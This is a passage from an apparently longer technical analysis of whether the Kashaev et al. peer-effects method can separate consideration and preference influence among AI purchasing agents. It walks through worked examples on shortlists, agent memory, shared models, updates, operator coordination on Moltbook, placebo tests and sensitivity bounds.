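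Kashaev and colleagues instead used a formula in which a firm's attention to a city and its expected profit there depend on the city's characteristics and on the number of stores. The coefficients differ between the two firms but not between cities. Because the choice is yes-or-no, they assumed the preference links and estimated only the consideration links between cities.

Without restrictions there would be $2^{9940}$ possible consideration networks. The study required the links to be the same for both firms and allowed a link only between cities that are in the same province, share a border or are among each other's five nearest neighbours. This left 563 candidate links. A greedy search started with all of them and repeatedly removed the link whose removal most improved the fit, until no single removal improved it. It kept 266 links.

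Such a search can stop at a network that is better than its immediate alternatives but not the best overall. The search also keeps any link whose removal would make the fit even slightly worse, so some of the 266 links are probably there by chance. Kashaev and colleagues give no confidence sets because these would have to account for errors in the estimated network, which they leave to future research. Readers therefore cannot tell which links are well supported.

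Heytea's estimated average probability of considering a city rises from 0.005 at the start of the data to 0.027 at the end, and Nayuki's rises from 0.029 to 0.82. Kashaev and colleagues cite news reports that Nayuki began a nationwide expansion in late 2017, while Heytea said in 2020 that it would keep focusing on the largest cities and provincial capitals. These accounts fit the estimated difference between the firms, but they are not evidence for any particular link between cities.

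The levels also depend on the assumed rate of one decision per unit of time. If the firms decided a tenth as often, the chance of opening a store at each decision would be ten times as high, and the estimates of attention, profit or both would have to change.

The conclusions depend heavily on the choice of model. Assuming that both firms always consider every city gave a far lower estimate of the probability that a firm opens a store in a city it has considered, because the model then attributed every failure to open to poor prospects. The estimated links matter less. In a simulation where both firms considered every city, almost all the cities had a store much sooner. In a simulation without the influence of neighbouring cities, the firms reached new cities at much the same pace but took longer to compete in the same ones.

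## Do software agents have peers that act through only one channel?

Most software agents probably don't have such peers unless an operator designs them that way. An agent built on a language model often reads its peers' choices in the same prompt as the suppliers it is choosing between, so any peer can affect it through both channels, changing which suppliers it considers and which it prefers. But the method of Kashaev and colleagues requires an agent with a peer that acts through both channels to also have a peer that acts through only one. Software agents can also violate the method's assumptions in four other ways, some more serious than others.

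| How the agent works | What an analyst can still recover | What would restore the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It reads peers' choices and the options in one prompt | Who influences whom | A search step that uses peer data, and a choosing step that never sees it |
| It weighs a shortlist of fixed length | Who influences whom | A search that returns every option above a set score |
| It remembers options it considered and rejected | Possibly nothing, because unconnected agents can look like peers | Notes that the operator logs or clears |
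| It responds to who a peer is and what the peer argues | Who influences whom, and which peers are consideration-only | Anonymous reports in a fixed format |
| It chooses in order to influence others | Who responds to whom, but not why | Instructions and information that cover only the current purchase |

The designs in the last column are proposals. Most would also make the agent less capable by withholding information it could use.

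### One prompt, both channels

Suppose Agent 3 writes to Agent 1 that it has switched to supplier 2 and is happy with the service. The message adds supplier 2 to Agent 1's options if Agent 1's search did not return it, and serves as a recommendation if the search did. The same sentence enters the same prompt in both cases, and this is also true of a message from any other colleague.

There is good evidence for the second effect. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed language models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, with one sentence added to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Some of the sentences were claims about other buyers, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." For six kinds of sentence, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least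 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price premium needed to reduce this to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The models saw both products and responded to price, so the sentences must have changed how they chose. The claims about other buyers came from sellers and described anonymous crowds, so a report of what a colleague bought might have a different effect.

If all of an agent's peers act through both channels, the method still finds them but labels them all preference-only, as the earlier example showed.

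### Overlooking an option or ranking it lower

An agent may not consider everything in its prompt. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, each with the hotels listed in two orders. Five models, all small open ones with at most about eight billion parameters, picked the first hotel in 88% to 100% of tasks, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded to the hotels' attributes, although two hardly reacted to price.

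More capable models also favour the first item when the options are nearly identical. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five recent models on tools described using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

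In another experiment, Li and colleagues offered the models two email tools, only one of which had a field for copying in another recipient. When the request didn't involve a copy, the models picked the tool listed first 81% to 100% of the time. When it did, all five models picked the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. This suggests that the models read both descriptions, rather than stopping at the first, and used the order as a tie-breaker, which is an effect on preferences in the two-channel model.

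When a capable model reads all of a short list, its consideration set is probably close to the whole list. Most of the narrowing happens earlier, when a search tool returns only some suppliers or the agent stops looking.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which these stages were separate. Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, chose which ones to contact, received proposals and paid for one. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. The agents accepted the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Some never waited for a second proposal, so later offers never entered their consideration sets. A business's position in the search results made little difference to the strongest models.

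A peer could affect which options an agent considers by changing what a search returns, whom the agent contacts or whose offer arrives first. An operator can log all of these events and so observe much of the consideration set directly, whereas Kashaev and colleagues had to infer it from choices.

A model sometimes draws up a list from its own knowledge, for example when a person asks it to suggest brands. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls such a list a generated set and repeats the same request to estimate how often each brand appears. An operator could do the same with a purchasing agent by rerunning its listing step many times with a peer on supplier 1 and many times with the peer on the default.

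### Building a single-channel peer

An operator can create a consideration-only peer by splitting the decision into two model calls. The first call searches for suppliers and can use the peer's current choice, for example by also looking up suppliers similar to the peer's. The second call receives the list, with prices and specifications, and picks from it without information about the peer. The peer can then change which suppliers reach the second call, but not how the agent chooses among them.

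The taxonomy of Gao and colleagues could help an analyst check that an agent works this way. It separates deciding from reasoning, and also distinguishes retrieving information from reasoning about information already in the context. If a peer's choice appears in the reasoning before the final pick, the separation has failed.

Information about the peer can also reach the second call indirectly. If the search puts colleagues' suppliers at the top, the order of the list reveals information about those colleagues, and models respond to order. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that such position effects are large, vary between models and are hard to remove by changing the interface. The operator should therefore shuffle the list before every decision. Descriptions can leak information too. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models rely mainly on descriptions to tell similar tools apart,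 so the operator would also have to remove phrases like "popular in your company".

For a peer to affect only an agent's preferences, the agent's search must ignore the peer, and its choosing step must learn the peer's choice only if that supplier is already on the list. Otherwise, the message could introduce a supplier that the search had missed.

One single-channel peer can be used to test the others, so the operator doesn't have to rebuild every connection. For example, a company could add a simple scripted purchasing agent whose choices affect only Agent 1's search. Step 2 should classify this agent as consideration-only, which would be a useful check on the method. Step 3 could then use it to test whether each of Agent 1's other peers affects consideration as well as preferences. The script would have to switch suppliers often enough for its choices to coincide with many combinations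 of the other peers' choices.

### Shortlists with a fixed number of places

Even a peer that affects only the search can fail the test for a consideration-only peer. Many search tools return a fixed number of results, so a supplier can enter the list only by displacing another, and the two-channel model rules out such displacement.

In an invented example, an agent with two peers, F and G, chooses between two suppliers and a default. Its search tool shortlists one supplier by weighted random choice. Each supplier has a weight of 1, plus 2 for every peer that currently uses it. The agent buys from the shortlisted supplier 80% of the time and otherwise takes the default. F and G affect only the shortlist, so they are consideration-only peers in the ordinary sense.

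| Peers' choices | Weights of suppliers 1 and 2 | Chance that supplier 1 is on the shortlist | Chance that the agent buys from supplier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the default | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| F on supplier 1 | 3 and 1 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| G on supplier 2 | 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| F on supplier 1, G on supplier 2 | 3 and 3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

When G is on the default, F's adoption of supplier 1 multiplies the agent's chance of buying from it by 1.5. When G is on supplier 2, the same move multiplies it by 2. The double difference is

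$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.20}-\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}=\ln 2-\ln 1.5=\ln\tfrac43\approx0.29$$

A consideration-only peer should have a double difference of zero, but F's is larger than the 0.2256 for Agent 3, which does affect preferences. The method would therefore classify F as affecting how the agent picks, and by symmetry G as well. Since the two peers have equal effects and there is no other peer to compare them with, it would label both preference-only when both are consideration-only. It would still correctly identify both as peers.

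The error shrinks as the catalogue grows. With $M$ suppliers competing for the single place, the double difference is

$$\ln\frac{(M+2)^2}{M(M+4)}$$

which is about 0.03 for ten suppliers. An analyst would need a very long log to distinguish that from zero, and would usually give F the correct label because the data were too noisy to reveal the competition.

If the list is ordered by popularity, the competition for first place can have a much larger effect. Suppose the same two suppliers are both on the list, the one with more peers comes first, and ties are ordered randomly. Suppose also that the agent makes 90% of its purchases from whichever supplier comes first. When F adopts supplier 1, that supplier's share of the agent's purchases rises by a factor of 1.8 if G is on the default and by a factor of 5 if G is on supplier 2, so the double difference is about 1.02.

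A fixed-length list doesn't ruin everything after step 1. If the operator knows from the agent's design that F affects only the shortlist, the calculation that removes a supplier from the menu still works in the one-place example. F's adoption of supplier 2 multiplies that supplier's chance of being on the shortlist by 1.5 and lowers the agent's purchases from supplier 1 from 0.40 to 0.20. The formula from step 5 gives

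$$\frac{1.5\times0.40-0.20}{1.5-1}=0.80$$

This is correct because, without supplier 2, the agent would always find supplier 1 on the shortlist and buy from it 80% of the time. With longer shortlists, the result would generally be only approximate.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) includes such a list in a theoretical model of an AI shopping assistant, which always recommends exactly two of three products. Replacing the second product on the list can make a shopper abandon the first, even though the first has become cheaper. The two-channel model can represent this effect because its choice rule may depend on the whole consideration set, but it can't represent a limit on the number of places on the list.

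A search tool could avoid the problem by scoring each supplier only on that supplier's description and users, and returning every supplier above a fixed score. The list would then vary in length, and a peer's adoption of supplier 2 couldn't push supplier 1 off it. Any random variation in the scores would also have to be independent across suppliers. If the list must have a fixed length, the operator can at least log each shortlist and check whether supplier 1 appears less often when a peer uses supplier 2.

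### Notes on rejected options

Agents often keep notes as they work. The shopping agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* saw only the part of a web page on the screen. Before each action, they wrote down their thoughts and a short-term memory, and they could read these notes for the rest of the task. The notes do no harm if they disappear after each purchase. If they carry over, the agent may consider a supplier today because it looked at that supplier last month and bought elsewhere.

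Besides breaking the exclusion restrictions, this kind of memory can create links to agents that are not peers. Suppose that F used to buy from supplier 1, which led the agent to look at that supplier and write a note about it. F has since gone back to the default, but another agent, H, later copied F and still uses supplier 1. H has no effect on the agent, but H's current choice is a sign that F once used supplier 1, and so that the agent's notes probably mention it.

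For example, supplier 1 might appear in the agent's notes for 50% of decisions while only H is using it, and for 30% while nobody is. If the agent always considers a supplier in its notes and considers any other supplier a quarter of the time, it considers supplier 1 in 62.5% of the first group of decisions and 47.5% of the second. H would seem to increase the agent's attention to supplier 1 by about a third. More data would only make this false link look more certain. Hidden memory is therefore the most serious of the five problems for an analyst who wants only a map of who influences whom.

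It is also the easiest to fix in software. An agent's notes, unlike a shopper's memory, are usually text in a file. The operator can save them with each decision, and the analyst can then limit comparisons to decisions made with the same notes. Kashaev and colleagues treat past choices in the same way. Their argument should also apply to notes, because it uses only changes in the peers' current choices, but they don't prove that it does.

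Comparing only decisions made with the same notes leaves a smaller sample for each comparison. If the notes record only whether the agent considered each of two suppliers last time, there are four possible versions, and 800 decisions would give about 200 for each if all were equally common. Notes in free text might never repeat exactly. A simpler solution is to start every purchase with a fresh conversation and let the agent remember only what it bought, which the log already contains.

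### Who spoke, and what they argued

Language models are influenced more by peers from their own group than by peers from another, but the two-channel model treats peers that act through the same channels as interchangeable. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) asked 12 open models questions with one correct answer, after showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants in every condition. The models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another.

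Even an arbitrary label affected which majority the model followed. When Soffer and colleagues assigned it to "Group Blue" without further explanation, it followed a blue majority 16.4% of the time and a green one 4.2% of the time. If one participant from the other group gave the correct answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, in 21.4% of cases.

Asking the models to reason before they answered removed most of these differences. The rates fell to 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group. Agents that reason at length before each purchase may therefore treat their peers more alike.

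The number of peers also matters. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer a question, showed them messages from six simulated peers, and asked again. They varied how many peers committed to an answer, splitting those peers evenly between the correct answer and a wrong one. The models changed their answers 25.3% of the time when no peer committed, 31.2% with two, 31.5% with four and 34.9% with six. Each extra peer thus tended to add less, which is compatible with the peer-effect model's requirement that a second consideration peer has a different proportional effect from the first. But these are changes in final answers, so they don't show what happened to consideration. When the peers disagreed, using a job title to label one of them as an authority raised the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%.

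Much of the method still works when peers have unequal influence. Step 1 compares decisions in which one particular agent has or hasn't adopted a supplier, so it doesn't assume two peers are equal. Step 2 still gives a double difference of zero for a consideration-only peer, because that peer multiplies the choice probability by its own fixed factor, whatever the factor is. Step 5 also works if the analyst measures that factor for the same peer whose choices are used to remove the supplier. The probe constructed from two other peers fails, as in the earlier example of unequal trust.

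In the experiments of Qu and colleagues, peers gave answers without reasons. Real agents may send arguments, and the log's choice configuration doesn't record how good those arguments were. Random variation in their quality matters little, because the choice probabilities average over it. A larger problem arises if an agent that adopts supplier 1 also writes that supplier 2 is unreliable. Its adoption of supplier 1 may then change whether others consider supplier 2, which the model rules out.

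*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes removing names from the messages agents exchange in a debate, so each agent sees the arguments but not who made them. A purchasing system could go further and replace the messages with a count, such as "two colleagues use supplier 1". The agent would then have no basis for treating one colleague differently from another.

If all of an agent's colleagues reach it only through one anonymous count, they all act through the same channels. When that count affects both consideration and preferences, the agent has no single-channel peer, so the exclusion restriction fails. An operator who wants equal influence and separate channels would need to divide the colleagues into groups. The search step could then receive a count from one group and the choosing step a count from another.

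### Agents that plan for their effect on others

The two-channel model leaves out foresight, but some software agents may have a reason to plan ahead. Suppose a company gets a discount if three departments use the same supplier, and each department's agent has this information. One agent might switch to supplier 2 earlier than it otherwise would, to make it more likely that two others will follow.

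Selling agents have an even clearer reason to try to change what others consider. In the model of Guo and colleagues, sellers set their prices knowing that a lower price can get them onto a shopper's shortlist. An agent that sets prices for a seller would choose them with that aim.

Some kinds of planning are harmless to the method. If an agent always favours supplier 2 because it wants others to notice that supplier, this preference is part of how it ranks the options and doesn't vary with its peers' choices. In their study of tea chains, Kashaev and colleagues similarly allow a firm's expected profit from a new store to include the value of later moves that they don't model explicitly.

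Planning causes problems when it depends on what others are doing. An agent that needs two more departments for the discount will find supplier 2 more attractive if a colleague has already chosen it. Step 1 correctly detects that the colleague's choice affects the agent's, but this link would disappear without the discount, even if the two agents still saw each other's choices. And a colleague assumed to affect only the agent's search now also affects its preferences, because the agent's plan depends on which supplier the colleague has chosen.

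Keeping information about peers out of the choosing step prevents the second problem, since the agent can't adjust its plan to choices that it can't see. The operator could also instruct each agent to get the best deal on the current purchase alone, although this would hurt a company that wanted the discount. To test whether an agent takes its influence on others into account, the operator could hide a random selection of its purchases from its peers, tell the agent beforehand which ones are hidden, and check whether it chooses differently for those.

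## Can influence be separated from shared models, operators and events?

Influence can be separated from shared models, operators and events only in part. An analyst can separate influence from a common cause if the log records that cause, or if the cause changes slowly enough that the analyst can compare decisions made while it stayed the same. A hidden cause that changes quickly can produce the same data as influence, no matter how long the log is.

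Kashaev and colleagues deal with common causes mainly by assumption. They assume fixed choice rules, independent clocks, and random shocks to an agent's attention that don't depend on what the other agents are using. They leave prices and other outside conditions out of the notation and suggest reading the results as if those conditions were held constant, which works only for conditions an analyst can observe.

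These assumptions fit software agents less well than tea chains. A dozen agents may run on one model, share a prompt template and an operator, and read the same news feed. A tool outage or model update can then change all their choices at the same time.

### A hidden state that looks like influence

Suppose two purchasing agents never see each other's choices. Supplier 1 alternates between spells of good and bad service, which the log doesn't record. Each agent picks supplier 1 with probability 0.8 in a good spell and 0.2 in a bad one. Good and bad spells are equally common, and each spell lasts much longer than the time between decisions.

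If the second agent's last choice was supplier 1, there is an 80% chance that the spell is good. The first agent then picks supplier 1 with probability

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

If the second agent's last choice was the default, the probability is $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32$.

Step 1 of the method compares these two numbers, whose logarithms differ by about 0.75. With 800 decisions per agent, that difference is about nine standard errors from zero by the usual formula, so the method reports a link in each direction. But if the operator forced the second agent to use supplier 1, the first agent would still choose supplier 1 half the time.

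A hidden state can also produce a misleading channel. Take three unconnected agents and two suppliers, one of which is having a good spell at any time. Each agent picks the better supplier with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.2, and the default with probability 0.2. An agent's probability of picking supplier 1 is then 0.4 when both other agents are on the default, 0.5 when one of them has moved to supplier 1, and 0.3 when one has moved to supplier 2. If the other two are on different suppliers, it is 0.4 again. The double difference is

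$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}-\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.06$$

Since this isn't zero, the method classifies both of the other agents as affecting preferences. Their effects are the same size, so it labels both preference-only. The finished map has all six possible links, all of them false. When a map shows every agent influencing every other agent equally, an analyst should suspect a common cause.

### Shared tastes and shared reactions

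A shared preference that never changes does not create false links. If two agents run on the same model and each picks supplier 1 with probability 0.8 at every decision, they will often choose the same supplier. But the first agent's probability is 0.8 whichever supplier the second is using, so step 1 finds no link between them.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, show how strongly agents can agree without being told what the others are choosing. They simulated fifty agents that each hired one of twenty freight carriers every day for thirty days. In one simulated market, agents built on an OpenAI model sent between 34 and 38 of their 50 first-day requests to the same carrier, although their prompts said nothing about the others' choices that day. Agents built on models from Anthropic and Google also chose that carrier most often. Splitting the fifty agents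 among the three companies' models had no clear effect on how concentrated the choices were at the end of the month, though with only five runs a modest effect could have been missed.

The later days of the simulation would be harder to analyse. The favourite carrier filled up and raised its price, and in one run its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. If the log left out prices, an analyst who pooled the whole month would see agents using the carrier together in the first days and avoiding it together later, which would look like imitation. The only real influence between the agents had the opposite effect, since each purchase raised the price and made the carrier slightly less attractive to everyone else.

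A shared model therefore matters most when circumstances change, because agents built on it tend to react alike. Studies of errors give some idea of how similarly different models react, since each new question is a change that every model faces.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

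Using models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found an average correlation between two models' errors of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. With that much overlap, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that the nine are worth:

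$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

The two unconnected agents in the example above have a correlation of 0.36 between their choices, so the example is no more extreme than these measurements. (They are measurements of errors on test questions, though, and purchases may differ.)

Controlling for how hard each question looks would also not be enough. Kohli grouped the questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, but this grouping accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what nine independent voters would have achieved. An analyst of agent logs who controls for a few visible features of each task could similarly miss most of what the agents have in common.

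Different models sometimes make different choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Mixing models may therefore make agents less likely to react in the same way in some markets, but an operator would have to check this for the products in question.

### Updates and outages

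A single change can create a false link between two agents. If an update raises each agent's probability of picking supplier 1 from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through the log, and the agents choose independently within each half, an analyst who pools the halves will find that each agent picks supplier 1 with probability 0.68 when the other does and 0.32 when the other doesn't.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted substantially between products. It had favoured items in the bottom row of the page, but after the update it favoured those in the top row. An agent's choices could have shifted in this way without its operator changing anything.

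Treating the updated agents as new ones removes the false link, but a provider might change a model without changing its name. An operator could detect this by giving the model the same test purchases every day and watching for a sudden change in its answers. An outage is easier to handle, because tool errors usually appear in the log and the analyst can drop the decisions they affected.

### One operator behind many accounts

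Several agents may also act together because one person directs them. Companies usually record who operates each of their agents, but an analyst studying a public platform may have to guess who the operators are.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to distinguish human-directed accounts from autonomous ones on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 and admits only AI agents. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts operated its 1.5 million registered agents. The agents run on a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes each one regularly, usually every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any moment, which should disrupt the regular timing.

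Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the time between an account's posts, divided by the average time between them. It is zero for a perfectly regular account. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the fourteen days studied, Li interpreted the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

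However, an irregular rhythm is weak evidence of human influence. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts each time with probability 0.25. Its coefficient is $\sqrt{1-0.25}\approx0.87$, well outside the autonomous range. An agent that decided at the random times assumed by Kashaev and colleagues would score about 1, on the edge of the human-influenced range. A single interruption can also raise the coefficient. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours give about 1.5, so an analyst has to leave out gaps caused by the platform itself.

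Moltbook had such an interruption when a security breach took it offline for about 44 hours. Every agent needed new login credentials before it could return. Li treats the shutdown as the main test of the classification, and reports that accounts with irregular rhythms came back first, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents resuming before human operators re-engaged. That explanation conflicts with the first finding. Since every agent needed a person to renew its credentials, the order of return may show only which owners were paying attention. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the classification's error rate is unknown.

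The evidence of coordination is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li collected in the first part of the study, and nearly all of them on one day. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, typically 12 seconds apart. An analyst looking for influence would find that a comment from one of these accounts strongly predicted a comment from another. A script was probably working through a list of posts, so the four accounts are better treated as one agent. Li concludes that one person controlled them, but also found that their comments were more varied than ordinary ones, which could mean that there were several operators or that the prompts were deliberately varied.

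A human operator can pass influence from one agent to another or be a common cause of both agents' choices. If a person sees that agent A has switched supplier and tells agent B to do the same, A's choice has changed B's through that person, so A is a peer of B under the behavioural definition. If the person decides on the switch first and then instructs both agents, neither has influenced the other. The choices may look the same in both cases, so the operator should log human instructions and what prompted them.

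### Agents that resemble their peers

Besides common causes from outside the network, similarity between agents can also affect which of them are connected. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, from environmental confounding, the tendency of people with ties to experience the same conditions. Both apply to software agents. A platform may show an agent posts by similar accounts, and a company may put agents with similar jobs in one workspace, where they share tools and deadlines.

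*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that data on ties and behaviour generally can't separate influence from the similarity that led people to form ties, if that similarity is hidden. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends because both love thrills, and Joey jumps off a bridge. Joey's jump suggests that Joey loves thrills, and the friendship makes it likely that Ian does too. Because people who love thrills are more likely to jump, Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's even if Ian pays no attention to it.

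Controlling for Ian's past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because that behaviour reveals the hidden trait only imperfectly. Assuming linear relationships doesn't solve it either. Shalizi and Thomas also showed that a popular argument based on one-way friendships can mistake other differences between people for influence. The argument applies when Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, the argument treats the difference as evidence of influence. The same difference appeared in their simulated network, which had no influence. It can arise whenever people who are named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

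A long log of one fixed group helps separate influence from fixed traits. A trait that never changes and always has the same effect can't explain why an agent's behaviour varies from week to week. The method of Kashaev and colleagues compares each agent only with itself at other times, so such a trait drops out. The difficulty returns when the trait governs how agents respond to events. Two coding agents might be in the same workspace because both build websites, and this constant specialism might also lead both to change tools when a new web framework comes out.

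Feeds can create this kind of overlap without measuring similarity. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between Moltbook agents came through new posts in the feed. Agents that wake at the same hour see the same new posts, and may also read the same news elsewhere.

Kashaev and Lazzati's model, in which an agent attends to only some of its potential peers at each decision, already includes one form of selection. The chance that an agent attends to a particular peer depends on both their current choices, so the agent may pay more attention to peers that already agree with it.

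In the two-agent case, suppose that an agent attending to the other makes the same choice with probability 0.8, and an agent not attending picks either of two options with equal probability. The agents then agree 80% of the time if they always attend to each other, 71% if they attend only when they already agree, 62% if they attend only when they differ, and 50% if they never attend. An analyst who assumed constant attention would therefore misjudge how strongly the agents respond to a peer they have noticed.

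Kashaev and Lazzati prove that a long record of choices identifies each agent's potential peers. To recover the attention probabilities as well, they need at least three agents of the same known type with different numbers of peers. The model suits a feed that favours accounts with similar recent choices, as long as each account appears independently of the others. It doesn't cover selection on a hidden trait, because attention in the model depends only on agents' known types and logged choices.

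### What fixed effects and time controls can repair

A fixed effect is a separate baseline for each agent, or for each pair of agents. It removes constant differences, such as one agent's stronger tendency to choose supplier 1. The two-channel method already estimates each agent's probabilities separately, so adding fixed effects helps little. In the example of good and bad spells, both agents choose supplier 1 half the time in the long run, and giving each a separate baseline leaves the false link unchanged.

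An analyst can do better by looking for information about the hidden state. The next table shows the first agent's probability of picking supplier 1 under different comparisons, assuming the spell lasts through all the choices used. Without influence, the two columns should be equal.

| Decisions compared | Second agent on supplier 1 | Second agent on the default |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 0.68 | 0.32 |
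| First agent's last choice was supplier 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Four of the first agent's last five choices were supplier 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| All within one good spell | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first agent's own recent choices help because they indicate whether the spell is good. The gap remains large with only one earlier choice, which is weak evidence. Five choices give much stronger evidence, but only if the spell has lasted through all five decisions.

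Time controls are meant to remove false links caused by shared events. The analyst divides the log into short periods and compares decisions only within the same period. If an event lasts a week and the agents decide hourly, comparisons within a day will remove nearly all of the false link. If it lasts two hours, they will remove very little. The comparison also requires the second agent to change its choice within a period, so short periods can discard most of the evidence about real influence.

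A simpler control makes one adjustment per period for the whole group, which subtracts whatever affected all fifty agents equally, such as a shared outage. It wouldn't remove the effect of the new web framework, which affects only the agents that build websites, and those may be the same agents that seem to influence one another.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test checks for influence where none is possible. If the method still finds some, part of the influence it finds elsewhere is probably false too.

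One version of the test uses the second agent's *next* choice, which can't have affected the first agent's current one. In the example, with the second agent's last choice held at supplier 1, the first agent picks supplier 1 with probability 0.76 if the second agent's next choice is also supplier 1, and 0.50 if it is the default. This difference correctly indicates a common cause.

The test can also give a false alarm. If the first agent influences the second, the second agent's next choice will depend on the first agent's current one, and the test will fail even with no common cause. In a group with mutual influence, only a passed test is easy to interpret, and the test can still pass when a short event caused both choices. Suppose a supplier offers a one-day discount, and the second agent buys in the morning and the first in the afternoon. The discount is over by the time the second agent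 decides again, so its next choice gives no evidence about what caused the two purchases.

Another version uses a peer that the agent couldn't have seen. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Elwert and Christakis that compares one person's apparent influence with that of an equally similar person who could not have had any influence. The second person's apparent influence must come from similarity, so if the first person's is larger, the difference is presumably real influence.

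This comparison is much easier with software agents, because an operator can copy one. The copy would run on the same model and instructions, read the same feed and record its choices where no other agent can see them. In the example, the copy would seem to have the same influence as the second agent, which would show that the link is false.

The choices of several copies could serve as a proxy for the hidden state. If eight of ten hidden copies are currently on supplier 1, the spell is almost certainly good, and the gap between the columns of the table falls below a tenth of a percentage point. The copies can all decide within minutes, whereas an agent's own past choices are spread over a longer period, so this would work for a state that changes every few hours. Each comparison would need ten extra model calls.

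The copies must be exposed to the same events as the agents they stand in for. A copy that places no real orders never receives a late delivery, so it can't reveal a common cause that works through deliveries. The copies also shouldn't see the choices of the agent under study, because they may imitate it, and their agreement with it would then look like influence in the wrong direction.

### Outside variation and sensitivity bounds

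The characteristics of friends of friends help with the reflection problem and can also help with hidden causes. *Peer Effect Estimation in the Presence of Simultaneous Feedback and Unobserved Confounders* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines them with neural networks to allow for complicated relationships. The method still needs a known network, and it would fail if the hidden cause also affected the characteristics of friends of friends.

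When no such variation is available, an analyst can still ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. Clark (2026) does this for a known network observed twice in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*. Clark starts with a risk ratio, which measures how many times as likely people are to do something if a connected person did it earlier. Clark then divides this ratio by the largest bias that an assumed degree of hidden similarity could cause, which gives a lower bound on the effect of influence. If the bound is above one after allowing for chance, that degree of similarity can't explain the whole result.

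Clark applied the method to two 2008 votes in the US House of Representatives. A bank rescue bill failed, and an amended version passed four days later, with 58 members switching from no to yes. Voting behaviour appears to have spread between connected members. This conclusion holds if Clark allows for mild hidden similarity between them, but not if the similarity is moderate or strong.

The conclusion depends on how strong a hidden state the analyst assumes. In the example of the two purchasing agents, the risk ratio is $0.68/0.32\approx2.1$. A hidden state that doubles the chance of picking supplier 1, and is at most twice as common when the other agent is on supplier 1, can produce a ratio of at most 1.33. An analyst who thought nothing stronger was plausible would divide 2.1 by 1.33, get 1.6, and wrongly conclude that one agent influences the other. In the example, the hidden state quadruples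 the chance of picking supplier 1 and is four times as common when the other agent is on supplier 1. A state that strong can produce a ratio of up to 2.29, so it can account for the 2.1 without any influence.

Clark's bounds assume that the hidden trait stays the same between the two observations and that the analyst has measured any relevant condition that changes, so they don't cover an unrecorded outage or model update. Clark notes that with only two observations per pair, an analyst can't give each pair its own baseline. Agent logs contain many observations per pair, so an analyst can remove fixed differences between pairs directly, but this doesn't remove the effects of unrecorded events.

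## What do the logs of AI-agent social networks show about influence?

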